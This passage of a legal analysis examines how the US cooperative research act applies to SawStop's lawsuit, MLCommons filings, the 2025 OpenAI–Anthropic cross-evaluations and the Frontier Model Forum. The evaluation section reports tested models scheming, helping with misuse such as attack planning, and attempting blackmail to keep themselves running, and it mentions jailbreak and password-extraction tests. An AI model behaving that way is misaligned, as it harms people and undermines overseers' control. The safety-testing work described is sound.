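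In October 2015 an appeals court revived the boycott claim by two votes to one. At that early stage SawStop only had to describe a plausible agreement, and Agee pointed out that companies can keep a product off the market in different ways, with one refusing to negotiate while another stalls or makes an offer that nobody would accept. The court agreed with the trial judge that the two claims about standards should be dismissed, along with every claim against several companies that SawStop had not linked to any conspiracy. On June 20, 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear the makers' appeal (Pro Remodeler, *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*, 2016).

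SawStop lost anyway, because it had sued too late. The trial judge ruled for the makers again in 2016, noting that both of SawStop's founders were lawyers (Hilton (2016), in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc.*). The appeals court affirmed in April 2018. The alleged harm from the boycott had occurred by 2002, so the four-year limit would normally have expired in 2006 (Fina and Stevens (2018)). SawStop argued that the makers had hidden their agreement, which can suspend the time limit, and that it had learned of the boycott only in 2010, from a Ryobi engineer's testimony. The court held that SawStop had actually known of its claim by 2003. No court decided whether there had been a boycott.

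### What the saw makers had filed

The Federal Register confirms that the table-saw makers filed notices of both their joint projects. Notices from the Department of Justice in December 2003 and the Federal Register (2006) give the dates and members. The start dates in the table come from SawStop's complaint.

| | Blade-contact venture | Blade-guard venture |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged start | October 2003 | November 2004 |
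| Notification | October 23, 2003 | November 2, 2006 |
| Notice published | December 1, 2003 | December 12, 2006 |
| Limit on damages from | About November 22, 2003 | About December 2, 2006, if the filing was on time |
| Main members | Black & Decker, Hitachi, Pentair, Bosch, Ryobi | Black & Decker, Makita, Bosch, Techtronic |
| Purpose | Skin sensing, blade braking, blade guards | Mechanical blade guards |

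The second filing may have been late. If the makers signed a written agreement in November 2004, the 90-day deadline passed in February 2005. But they may have worked together for a time without a written agreement, and the published notice does not give the date of any agreement.

The first notice is more detailed than most. It discloses that the members would share confidential information and patents, split any royalties with the Power Tool Institute, and license the results to the public for a non-discriminatory fee based on the technology's development cost. It would be hard to argue that the members hid the nature of the project. SawStop's complaint was instead about an agreement two years earlier to keep an outsider's invention off the market.

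The Act would not have protected that agreement. Section 4301(b)(3) excludes agreements to restrict the licensing of inventions that the venture did not develop, and (b)(6) excludes agreements about what members make outside the venture. The notices also describe only research and development. Reinhart, a law firm that defended some of the makers, puts SawStop's claim at $200 million before trebling. If SawStop had proved the boycott, the makers would have owed $600 million, whether or not they had filed notices of their research. The Act's limit on damages could have applied only to harm caused by the joint projects.

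On the claims about standards, the 2004 amendments would have left the makers with their ordinary liability even if Underwriters Laboratories had been eligible and had filed, because the makers took part in the safety panel as members.

### Using a filing as evidence

When SawStop appealed in 2014, the makers also used their notification as evidence against the conspiracy claim. *Defendants-Appellees' Joint Response Brief*, by their lawyers Harkrider, Dagen, DiMuro and colleagues, cited the Act to argue that companies with a secret conspiracy would hardly have announced their venture to the Justice Department, the FTC and the public. The brief contrasted the saw makers with record companies that had allegedly hidden parts of their contracts to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

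The argument is reasonable about the venture itself, but it hardly applies to the alleged boycott, which predated the venture and which nobody had disclosed. It also seems to go further than section 4305(g) allows, because the makers used their filing as evidence that they had not conspired rather than to claim the limit on damages. A court that enforced the provision strictly would probably have ignored the argument.

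The published notice may also have helped the makers argue that the suit came too late. A plaintiff who wants more time to sue because of concealment must show that it looked into its suspicions with reasonable care, which is harder when the government has published a notice naming its competitors and the technology they plan to develop. Midpage's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2018), a summary of the final ruling, lists the December 2003 notice among the facts of the case. How much weight the judges gave it is unclear, since the founders had suspected collusion since 2000 or 2001. The restriction in 4305(g) could also be an obstacle to using the notice this way.

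If courts accept this use of a notice, companies will have another reason to describe their venture fully when they file. A detailed notice extends the limit on damages to more of the venture's conduct, and it may also start the limitations period for people who might sue.

According to SawStop's complaint, the first saw project produced nothing. JLC's *Cutting Edge* reported that the second led to better blade guards across several competing brands. SawStop called both projects fakes, but the second did what its notice had described.

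### How often courts have applied the Act

In 1999, 15 years after the Act became law, Dougherty looked for decisions applying it and found none. Addamax is consistent with this because the appeals court mentioned the foundation's registration but did not rely on it. The saw litigation came later, but its main rulings depended on whether SawStop had described a plausible agreement and whether it had sued in time. It is unclear how many decisions have applied sections 4302, 4303 or 4304 since 1999, so Dougherty's finding is evidence only about the Act's early years.

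The limit on damages may have discouraged people from suing, which would explain the early shortage. Suppose a supplier has lost $20 million, has a 20 percent chance of winning, and would spend $8 million on lawyers, which it recovers only if it wins. Its expected legal cost is $6.4 million. With treble damages, its expected award is $12 million, so the suit is worth bringing. Against a notified venture, the expected award is about $4.9 million, even with five years of interest at 4 percent, so the supplier would do better not to sue.

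The same calculation suggests that the limit would not stop the largest claims. With a $200 million loss and the same odds and legal costs, the expected award against a notified venture is still almost $49 million. SawStop's claim was that large. Addamax litigated for seven years against a venture that had registered.

A second explanation is that few people had a reason to sue. The FTC speaker who said true joint ventures rarely face antitrust challenges was describing ventures in general, whether or not they had filed. Many research ventures have no product and no customers, so it is hard for anyone to show that a venture cost them money. The foundation was sued because it bought something, and the saw makers were sued because a competitor believed they had agreed to exclude it.

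The lack of decisions applying section 4302 favors this second explanation. The limit on damages applies only to ventures that filed a notification, so it cannot have discouraged suits against the many companies that cooperated without filing. Those companies could still have relied on section 4302, which applies without a filing. If plaintiffs had often sued them and asked for the per se rule, some judges would presumably have applied section 4302 by 1999, but Dougherty found none who had.

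The small number of decisions doesn't prove that there were few lawsuits. Courts may have applied the rule of reason under ordinary law without mentioning the Act, as the judges in Addamax did. Section 4303 comes up only after a plaintiff has proved both a violation and a loss, and most civil cases settle or fail before then. The Act might also have let a notified venture settle for a third of what it would otherwise have paid, without producing a decision.

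A better test would compare ventures that filed notifications with similar ventures that did not, looking at how often each group was sued and what it paid to settle. But settlements are usually confidential, and nobody has a list of the ventures that did not file. The reports that Congress ordered in 1993 would help only a little, because they were to cover cases brought by the Justice Department and the FTC, and Addamax and SawStop were private plaintiffs.

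Lawyers advising an AI lab cannot cite a ruling from these cases on how broadly to read a notification, what happens when a member files late, or how to divide damages between covered and excluded conduct. They have to rely on the wording of the Act, and the first lab to defend a notified venture may have to litigate those points at its own expense.

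## MLCommons and other AI consortia that have filed

MLCommons is a consortium that makes standard tests, called benchmarks, for comparing AI systems. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast computers train and run AI models, and its AILuminate benchmark measures how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons filed under the Act in 2020. Its founding members included Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta), which compete to build AI models. Labs that want to test models together can use its filings as a template.

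### How MLCommons described its work

MLCommons filed its original notification on September 15, 2020, and the Department of Justice published the notice two weeks later. The notice lists 46 members. According to the notice, MLCommons planned to advance machine learning and its benefits to society, do joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning", publish the results, and provide other resources to scientists and the public. The notice calls the project a "Joint Venture", the term used in the Act.

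The description does not mention safety. According to MLCommons' *Our Members* page, the consortium now builds "measurements for AI risk and reliability" along with its other benchmarks and datasets. Yet it reported no change in planned activity in its filings of December 2024, February, August and October 2025, and January 2026. The limit on damages for AILuminate therefore seems to depend on the 2020 wording.

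That wording is probably broad enough to cover safety testing, since asking a chatbot hazardous questions and grading its answers is a way of measuring a machine-learning system. Even Croissant, a format for describing datasets that *Get Involved* on the MLCommons site lists with its own working group, could count as one of the other resources for scientists. A project in which members jointly trained a safer model for their own use would be harder to fit in, since that is neither measurement nor a resource for the public.

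The description ends with a catch-all for any other activities the board of directors may approve. A court would probably give the catch-all little weight. Section 4305(a) requires a venture to disclose its nature and objectives, and if a catch-all were enough, any venture could use one to avoid reporting new work. MLCommons could remove most of the doubt about AILuminate by adding a sentence on safety testing to its next filing.

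The Act does not say whether releasing a testing tool counts as production, and the 2020 notice also bears on that question. MLCommons disclosed its members' identities and its objectives, as a research venture must, but the notice lacks the nationality statement in the Department's model notice for production ventures. MLCommons evidently regards its benchmarks as published research, and the Department printed the notice on that basis. If a court treated their release as production, the members would have to meet the conditions in section 4306.

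### Who has belonged

The founding members compete with one another in several markets. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm sell chips, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sell servers, and Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Alibaba and Baidu develop AI models. Harvard and three other universities joined them.

Of the 46 founders, 21 gave addresses outside the United States, five of them in mainland China. The addresses don't reliably indicate nationality, since the notice lists AMD in Canada and Baidu in California. The Act treats research ventures the same regardless of their members' nationality.

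Later filings recorded changes among the large member companies. In the filing of December 2, 2024, Huawei joined and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, left, according to the Department of Justice notice. IEIT Systems, which seems to be Inspur's server business under a new name, joined in the same filing. In the filing of October 30, 2025, Amazon joined and Alibaba left, as the Department of Justice reported in January 2026.

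OpenAI and Anthropic were not founding members of MLCommons, and none of the six updates it filed from December 2024 to January 2026 adds them. Each update lists only the changes since the last one, so a lawyer who needs to know who was a member on a given date has to read every notice since 2020.

Those six updates add 110 members, 72 of whom are individuals. The notices list each person's city but not their employer, so a researcher at a frontier lab could join without making the lab a party.

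The founding notice names "Arm Limited & Its Subsidiaries" but lists Google LLC without mentioning subsidiaries. Section 4303 limits damages according to the conduct, so an unlisted subsidiary might still benefit. But a lab whose safety researchers work for a separate company in the same corporate group would be wise to have the notice cover that company too.

### How often MLCommons files

MLCommons has updated its notification several times a year since 2021. In 2021, for example, it filed with the Department of Justice on February 12, April 28 and September 23. The table covers the six updates from December 2024 to January 2026.

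| Filed | Days since previous filing | Published | Days from filing to publication | Members added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024 | 172 | March 7, 2025 | 95 | 32 |
| February 26, 2025 | 86 | March 18, 2025 | 20 | 5 |
| May 16, 2025 | 79 | June 11, 2025 | 26 | 11 |
| August 5, 2025 | 81 | August 18, 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| October 30, 2025 | 86 | January 2, 2026 | 64 | 21 |
| January 29, 2026 | 91 | March 26, 2026 | 56 | 18 |

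The 2025 filings follow a quarterly schedule that fits the Act's 90-day deadline for reporting changes in membership. MLCommons's January 2026 filing reached the Department of Justice on the last permitted day for any company that had joined on October 31, the day after the previous filing.

MLCommons's December 2024 filing may have been late for some members. Its previous filing was on June 13, so anyone who joined or left between then and September 3 did so more than 90 days before the December filing. The notice does not give dates for the 32 arrivals and nine departures, so they may all have happened on or after September 3. If some happened earlier, a plaintiff could argue that MLCommons had failed to maintain its protection, at least for those members. An open consortium that files only twice a year routinely takes this risk.

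The government also missed its 30-day deadline for publishing three of the six notices. It had not published the December filing when MLCommons sent the next one in February, and the Department of Justice then published the two notices 11 days apart. Under the Act's rule on late notices, these delays should not have harmed the members in the end.

### Other groups that file

Software foundations use the Act in much the same way. The Federal Register's *Document Issue Table of Contents* (2026) for March 26 lists notices from 17 groups. Three support programming languages: the Rust Foundation, the OpenJS Foundation (JavaScript) and the R Consortium (R, a language for statistics). The June 22 table lists 11 groups, including the Rust Foundation again and the Bytecode Alliance, which develops tools for running untrusted code safely.

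| Group | Field | Filing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust Foundation | Programming language | Original, April 14, 2022 | May 13, 2022 |
| Rust Foundation | Programming language | Update, January 23, 2026 | March 26, 2026 |
| OpenGMSL Association | High-speed video and data links, mainly for vehicles | February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026 |
| National Advanced Mobility Consortium | Military vehicles and robotics | Update, October 20, 2025 | March 26, 2026 |

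These updates can be very small. In its January 2026 filing, the Rust Foundation reported that three members had joined and one had left. PRIA's *Bytecode Alliance Adds Akamai and F5* (2026) describes a similar change in membership, with Arm and Docker among the members that left.

The robotics group has been less careful. According to the Department of Justice notice of its October 2025 filing, it changed its name from the Robotics Technology Consortium in February 2015, which suggests that it had gone a long time without updating its notification. The Department then took 157 days to publish the notice.

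OpenGMSL is the only one of these groups that works mainly on hardware connections, and its technology links cameras and displays to processors. Neither list includes groups that design connections between AI chips, write protocols for AI agents or develop ways to trace where data came from. The Federal Register's *Document Issue Table of Contents* (2025) for June 11, which includes MLCommons, does not list any such groups either. Three days of notices are far too few to conclude that none have filed.

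The lists include both joint ventures and standards bodies, such as ASTM International, IEEE and the National Fire Protection Association. The standards bodies' filings do not protect their members.

MLCommons has some features of a standards body. It accepts companies, universities, nonprofits, government organizations and individuals "on a non-discriminatory basis". Its *Our Five Key Principles* recommends "grudging consensus over 51/49 votes", especially for big decisions, which would make it harder for one faction to win by recruiting voters, as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*. But MLCommons filed as a joint venture, so it has to report every change in membership, even when a single researcher joins or leaves. In return, the limit on damages protects its members, including Google and Nvidia.

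### Why they keep filing

A benchmark can hurt a company that scores badly, because buyers can use the results to compare competing products. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* reports more than 72,000 MLPerf performance results. A chip maker with poor results could claim that its rivals had designed the test to disadvantage it, and an AI developer could make the same claim about a safety grade. Such a claim might well fail, but MLCommons has well over a hundred members, and if the claim succeeded, the plaintiff could try to collect the whole judgment from the richest of them.

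Open membership adds to the risk, because a large company cannot vet everyone who joins or predict who will be a member next year. Turnover at MLCommons is fast. Four companies listed as new members in the December 2024 filing (Task Aware AI, GPTshop.ai, Decompute and FlexAI) had left by the October 2025 filing. Department of Justice (2023) records the departure of MosaicML, a company that trained language models, three years after the consortium first filed.

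Filing is cheap by comparison. MLCommons's updates are nearly identical except for the names and dates, so the main work is keeping an accurate list of members, which a consortium that collects dues needs anyway. Suppose each update costs $2,000 in staff and legal time, or $8,000 for four a year. For a $100 million loss, trebling would add $200 million to the judgment. Ignoring interest, the filings are worth their cost if the chance of such a judgment in a given year is more than

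$8,000 ÷ $200,000,000 = 1 in 25,000

Consortia like MLCommons also give up little privacy by filing. MLCommons already lists its members on its website, publishes its benchmarks and holds community events for nonmembers. Two labs planning a confidential project would give up more, since the public notice would reveal their partnership and the general subject of their work.

These incentives explain why groups file even when nobody has threatened to sue them. A filing is therefore poor evidence of antitrust risk, since a lawyer may advise a consortium to file even if they think a lawsuit is very unlikely.

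### How far the example helps frontier labs

Labs can cite MLCommons to counter the claim that joint AI testing is too unusual for the Act. Competitors have described measuring AI systems as a joint venture in a federal filing since 2020, and they now produce a safety benchmark within the same organization. The Justice Department's staff accepted the notification and have published many updates to it. A group of labs could borrow most of MLCommons's description and add an explicit reference to safety.

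MLCommons's filing is much weaker support for the claim that such testing is lawful. According to the Department of Justice's notices, MLCommons filed "for the purpose of" limiting damages "under specified circumstances". The August 2025 notice is typical and contains no opinion on the benchmarks or on whether they harm competition. The Department also does not screen members. Huawei appeared in the March 2025 notice after more than five years under US export restrictions.

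Popular summaries can make the protection sound broader than it is. PRIA says members of the Bytecode Alliance are "only responsible for actual damages if any legal issues arise", but members can still face injunctions, and the limit on damages doesn't cover conduct outside the notification. Section 4305(g) bars MLCommons from citing the Department's years of silence in its own defense, so labs in a different venture could hardly rely on that silence.

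MLCommons would also have a stronger defense than many lab partnerships if it were sued. It could argue under the rule of reason that small companies can join without paying, that outsiders can use its benchmarks, and that buyers get information they would otherwise lack. Three labs that tested one another's models in private could not make most of those arguments. They might point to other benefits, such as finding a dangerous flaw before release, but they would have to prove them.

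The comparison also depends on what members do with the scores. MLCommons can publish a poor safety grade and let the developer decide whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. But if members jointly promised to withhold the model, section 4301(b)(2) would exclude that promise from the Act's coverage.

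## The 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations: does joint safety testing qualify?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's AI models, and in August they published the results at the same time. Testing like this fits the Act's definition of a joint venture fairly easily. Getting the Act's protections is harder, because the rule of reason and the limit on damages both depend on the labs having a contract, and safety researchers at rival labs often want to cooperate without one.

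### What each lab tested

OpenAI tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own that ran ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) gives results in four areas:

- Instruction hierarchy, meaning whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. The Claude models did very well. Both of them, and o3, scored perfectly on a test in which users tried to extract a secret password.
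- Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The Claude models generally resisted this less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- Hallucination, or making up facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more.
- Scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

Anthropic tested the four OpenAI models in June and July. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, automated agents running on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and researchers wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could choose to do harm. o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. The other three OpenAI models were much more willing to help with misuse, such as planning a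 terrorist attack or, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports, making drugs. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

Both labs tested only models that were already public. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public API, the interface outside developers pay to use. Both labs relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Some of Anthropic's methods involved writing the opening words of a model's answer, which outsiders could not do through OpenAI's API.

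### The seven purposes

Section 4301(a)(6) lists seven purposes, and a venture needs only one of them.

Subparagraph (A) covers "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts". A model's answer to a prompt is an observable fact, and OpenAI studied such answers systematically in one set of tests by replaying the same series of prompts to each model to see whether the model would break its instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* also quotes Anthropic describing much of the field's work as "internal R&D".

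Subparagraph (B) covers "the development or testing of basic engineering techniques". OpenAI ran some tests both with and without Claude's step-by-step reasoning, and in one jailbreak scenario Claude did better without it. Those tests arguably tested a technique. But most of the exercise compared finished products, and the word "basic" suggests that Congress meant more general methods.

Subparagraph (C) mentions the "experimental production and testing of models", and Felstead cites it in support of joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. However, Congress wrote the phrase in 1984 and followed it with "prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes", so "models" probably meant working models of a device. A court could still treat an unfinished AI model as a prototype. The larger difficulty is that (C) covers putting findings into practice "for experimental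 and demonstration purposes", but Opus 4 and GPT-4o were already on sale. Joint tests of unreleased models would fit (C) better than the 2025 exercise did.

Subparagraph (D), which covers production, does not apply because the labs did not jointly make anything to use or sell. They therefore do not have to meet the conditions in section 4306.

Subparagraph (E) covers testing only when it is connected with production "by such venture". OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, so neither is the venture's product, and safety testing of these commercial products falls outside (E).

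Subparagraph (F) covers "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", which describes what the labs did with their results. OpenAI checked its research priorities against Anthropic's findings and reported that the two generally matched.

Subparagraph (G) allows any combination of the other six, so the labs don't have to assign each test to a category. The exercise should qualify under (A) and (F) even if a court rejected the arguments for (B) and (C).

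The exercise was probably joint enough for the definition, which requires only a "group of activities" by two or more persons. The labs relaxed safeguards for each other and coordinated publication. A plaintiff might still argue that there was no joint project, since Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls the exercise "simultaneous alignment assessments", which could describe two companies each doing its own research.

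The definition poses another problem for joint testing. Section 4301(b)(3) excludes an agreement to "require" the sharing of products that the venture did not develop, unless the members reasonably need the requirement to protect confidential information or results. Each lab developed its models on its own, so if the labs promised each other access, a plaintiff could argue that the promise falls outside the Act even though the testing qualifies. Section 4301(b)(2), on agreements "involving" the provision of a member's products, raises the same problem.

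The exclusions would cover many research ventures whose members contribute their own technology if read that literally. Congress seems to have intended a narrower scope. *National Cooperative Research Act*, a 1986 article in the High Technology Law Journal, explains that the definition and its exclusions were meant to keep a venture from influencing the price or output of goods its members sell elsewhere. Letting a competitor test a model affects neither price nor output. The scope of the exclusions mattered little in 2025, when anyone could pay to use the models, but it would matter more if labs promised each other access to unreleased ones.

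### Red-teaming, interpretability, training and shared computing

Labs might also want to work together on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) or alignment training (training models to behave as their developers intend). Some might share computing power for safety research. The table applies the same purposes to these projects, leaving out (G) because it only combines the others.

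| Purpose | Red-teaming | Interpretability | Alignment training research | Shared computing for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Experiments and systematic study | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the labs run joint experiments on it |
| (B) Basic engineering techniques | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | If they test techniques together on it |
| (C) Practical application for experiments | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, for a prototype tool | Yes, for experimental models | If they build experimental models on it |
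| (D) Production | No | No | Only if they jointly make a model to use or sell | If the venture supplies computing to its members |
| (E) Testing tied to the venture's production | No | No | Only if (D) applies | Only if (D) applies |
| (F) Exchange and analysis of research information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they also share results |

Red-teaming and interpretability fit the Act's definition most easily. Interpretability may require much deeper access than a public API gives, and a lab would want whatever its partner saw to stay secret. Secrecy doesn't disqualify the project, because the definition lets members run a venture "on a protected and proprietary basis".

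Alignment training research also qualifies while the labs are developing a method and trying it on experimental models. They can license the method to each other afterwards, and each can decide whether to use it in its own products. Training a model together for sale would be production. The conference report on the 1984 law, quoted in the 1986 article, denied protection to ventures whose "sole purpose" was to prepare a product for the market. Since 1993, such a venture has been able to qualify as joint production.

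Shared computing is the hardest case. Suppose three labs each put 5,000 chips into a cluster. If they run joint experiments on it, the cluster is a facility for their research, which the definition expressly allows. If each lab instead uses a third of the time for its own private safety tests, they are not studying anything together, and the venture is best described as producing a computing service for its members.

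Under that description, the limit on damages would apply only if the main facilities were in the United States. And if the chips are in data centers that the labs already run, section 4301(b)(7) excludes the production unless it involves a new product or technology. A small lab that borrowed a large lab's existing chips for its own tests might therefore get no protection from the Act, even though Felstead suggests pooling computing power partly to support smaller labs. Lending the chips could well be lawful anyway.

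### Whether the labs need a contract

The definition of a joint venture covers "any group of activities, including attempting to make, making, or performing a contract". The word "including" implies that a group of activities can qualify without a contract. The sections that give the protections use different wording, and each requires something more formal than the one before it in this table.

| Protection | Wording | What the labs need |
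|---|---|---|
| Legal fees after a baseless suit (4304) | A claim "based on the conducting of a joint venture" | A joint venture |
| Rule of reason (4302) | Conduct "in making or performing a contract" | A contract, written or not |
| Limit on damages (4303) | Conduct "within the scope of a notification" | A notification, due within 90 days of a "written agreement" |

Felstead noticed the mismatch between the definition and section 4302, and concluded that it might leave some desirable cooperation without protection.

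An understanding between two researchers can be enough for liability under the Sherman Act, even if no court would enforce it as a contract. The same understanding might be too informal for section 4302 to apply. Labs that cooperate casually could therefore be sued without having the statutory right to the rule of reason.

In practice they would probably get that test anyway. According to the 1986 article, no court had held joint research illegal per se, even before the Act. Losing the limit on damages would matter more, because ordinary antitrust law has no equivalent. Labs with nothing in writing could argue that they may notify at any time, since their deadline never started. The text does not forbid that, but section 4305 is clearly written for ventures with a written agreement.

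If two labs agree by email to test each other's models, relax certain safeguards and publish on the same day, a court might well find that they have made a binding contract. Under the conference report, courts should date the written agreement by ordinary principles of commercial contract law, so the 90-day filing period could start before any lawyer has seen the emails. If OpenAI and Anthropic had reached such an agreement on June 1, 2025, their deadline would have been August 30, three days after OpenAI published its results. It is unclear what the two labs signed or whether they considered filing.

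### The objection from speed

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that "well-drafted" safety projects could fall within the Act's broad definition. Schnabel and Crane are more pessimistic. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security, they argue that formal contracts often don't suit such fast-moving research, so notification "will generally not be available".

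Their typical case is a researcher who finds a danger that also affects other companies' models and needs to reach people there before an attacker exploits it. A busy researcher may not ask for a legal review if it means waiting, and a startup may have no lawyer available. They report that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of cooperation.

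This is reasonable evidence that antitrust advice holds researchers back, though it doesn't show how often the need for a contract was the reason. Schnabel and Crane also have a stake in the argument, since they developed a proposal for new legislation through the Law Reform Institute.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of work. The 2025 exercise took weeks, and each lab had to arrange for the other to test with fewer safeguards, so a short contract would have added little work. But Felstead's argument about what the definition covers does not help a researcher who phones another lab about a newly discovered jailbreak and has no contract to perform.

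Schnabel and Crane also make notification sound slower than it is. They are right that a formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months, but labs can start work before filing a notification.

### Could one agreement cover later projects?

Labs could sign a standing agreement instead of negotiating a contract for every project. The agreement would set rules for confidentiality, access and publication, and let researchers start a project with a short email. The labs would notify the government once. If a researcher at one member lab called a colleague at another about a jailbreak, the call would already be work under the contract.

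This would work only if the agreement contained real obligations. A statement that the labs intend to cooperate on safety, with details to follow, may not be a contract. The researchers would also have to stay within the agreement's terms, so an agreement about testing models for biological risks would not cover a joint project on training methods.

The notification has to be broad enough to cover later projects without becoming meaningless. The conference report requires labs to disclose the nature and objectives of their venture but not each research activity. It gives "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example of an inadequate description. A description like "joint testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities and for failures of their safeguards" is much more specific, and it would cover many projects the labs had not planned when they filed.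 MLCommons has relied on a description of similar breadth since 2020. If a later project needed a new filing, the labs would keep the limit on damages for the work they had already disclosed.

Failing to report a new member within 90 days is a greater risk. Section 4305 does not state the consequence, but according to the conference report, as the 1986 article explains, every member then loses the limit on damages, including those that joined at the start. A court might be more forgiving of a technical mistake, since the same report protects ventures that made a good-faith effort to comply. Even so, a standing agreement open to any AI developer would need someone to keep track of who had joined.

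A standing agreement therefore resolves most of the objection about contracts, but it doesn't cover labs that haven't signed. If the jailbreak also affects the model of a startup outside the agreement, a researcher who calls the startup is again cooperating informally. The agreement also doesn't entirely remove the need for lawyers, because a conversation about a dangerous model can easily turn to when its developer plans to release it. Lawyers could write rules for such conversations in advance, which is quicker than reviewing each call but depends on researchers following the rules.

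### Whether a safety motive matters

The labs' activity can meet the Act's definition whether or not they want to make AI safer. The definition's seven purposes describe kinds of activity, and according to the conference report, coverage depends "solely" on the definition, the legislative history and how courts interpret the Act. Two labs that study how easily models can manipulate people are doing systematic research whether they hope to prevent manipulation or to sell more advertising. Good intentions also do not bring excluded conduct within the Act, so an agreement to delay releasing a dangerous model gets no special treatment for its safety aim.

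The motive may matter slightly more when a court decides whether the venture is lawful, but labs shouldn't rely on it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Section 4302 requires courts to weigh factors "affecting competition", and the 1986 article notes that lawyers were already asking whether benefits unrelated to competition would count. Schnabel and Crane think public safety arguments still do badly under the rule of reason.

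Labs would do better to explain how their testing helps competition. OpenAI and Anthropic had a good case. Their published accounts show no agreement to sell less or charge more, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that the labs expected the results to help businesses choose between models. Each lab also kept its own tests. If they had replaced those with a single shared set, a plaintiff could have argued that they reduced competition in research. The conference report warns that mistakes do more harm when fewer groups are trying different approaches. For example, if a shared test failed to detect a dangerous ability, every lab relying on that test would miss the danger.

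The Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked the agencies in 2026 to presume that AI research ventures help competition if they limit themselves to work such as research, testing and validation. Such guidance would not bind a private plaintiff or turn an informal arrangement into a contract under section 4302.

Felstead suggests that the 2025 exercise may have covered only released models because the labs feared antitrust scrutiny. This is plausible, but labs also have commercial and security reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor. The definition gives them no reason to wait for a release, since subparagraph (A) covers experiments on any model and (C) fits unreleased ones best. However, testing unreleased models would give each lab an early look at what its rival was about to sell.

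## The Frontier Model Forum: does exchanging safety information qualify?

The 2025 tests were a single exercise by two labs, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, gives six companies a permanent channel for exchanging safety information. Most technical findings about attacks on models should qualify under the Act as research information. It is doubtful that information about customers qualifies, and release dates almost certainly do not.

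### What the members agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The members fund it through fees and supply the representatives on its board. Members must develop a frontier model, which the Forum's *Our mission* defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any startup.

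In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing information, after about a year of work with their lawyers on its scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
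- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and began among members only. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, they can improve their safeguards, design evaluations or look for weaknesses in their own systems. They can also create training data to fix a known safety gap, the permitted use closest to ordinary product development.

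Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says the exchanges helped members make their models safer, but gives no figures or specific cases. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. That would help its legal position, because an outsider could otherwise complain that the six largest developers were improving their products with information they withheld from smaller rivals.

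### Has the Forum filed?

A web search on December 6, 2026 found no Federal Register notice naming the Forum. It returned only notices about other groups, including one for MLCommons and a Department of Justice notice on the defense consortium's membership. A notice may still exist, because the search did not use the Federal Register's own search tool and the members could have filed under another name.

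If there is no notification, the members do not have the limit on damages, and they may have missed the 90-day deadline to file one. If the March 2025 agreement formed the venture, and they signed it on March 28, the day of the announcement, they had until June 26, 2025. The deadline may have passed earlier, because the Forum's executive director calls the document a "side agreement", which suggests that it supplements an older one. A new agreement, perhaps one that admits companies from outside the Forum, might give them another 90 days, but a court would have to decide whether it had formed a new venture or only continued the old one.

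The members can still claim the protections that apply without a filing. Because they have a signed agreement, they can more easily meet the contract requirement in section 4302 than researchers who cooperate by phone. A plaintiff could argue that a lab that volunteers a jailbreak is not performing a contract, because it has no obligation to share. The restrictions on use are a stronger basis for the members' claim because they bind recipients.

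It is unclear why the members would not file. The public notice would reveal little, since the Forum already publishes their names and the categories of information they share. Schnabel and Crane's objection that formal contracts don't suit fast-moving research applies less to companies that already have such a contract.

### Research information and the two exclusions

The Forum's exchanges fit best under section 4301(a)(6)(F), the purpose that covers research information. A jailbreak that one lab's testers discovered is research information in the ordinary sense, and so are the results when several labs try it on their own models.

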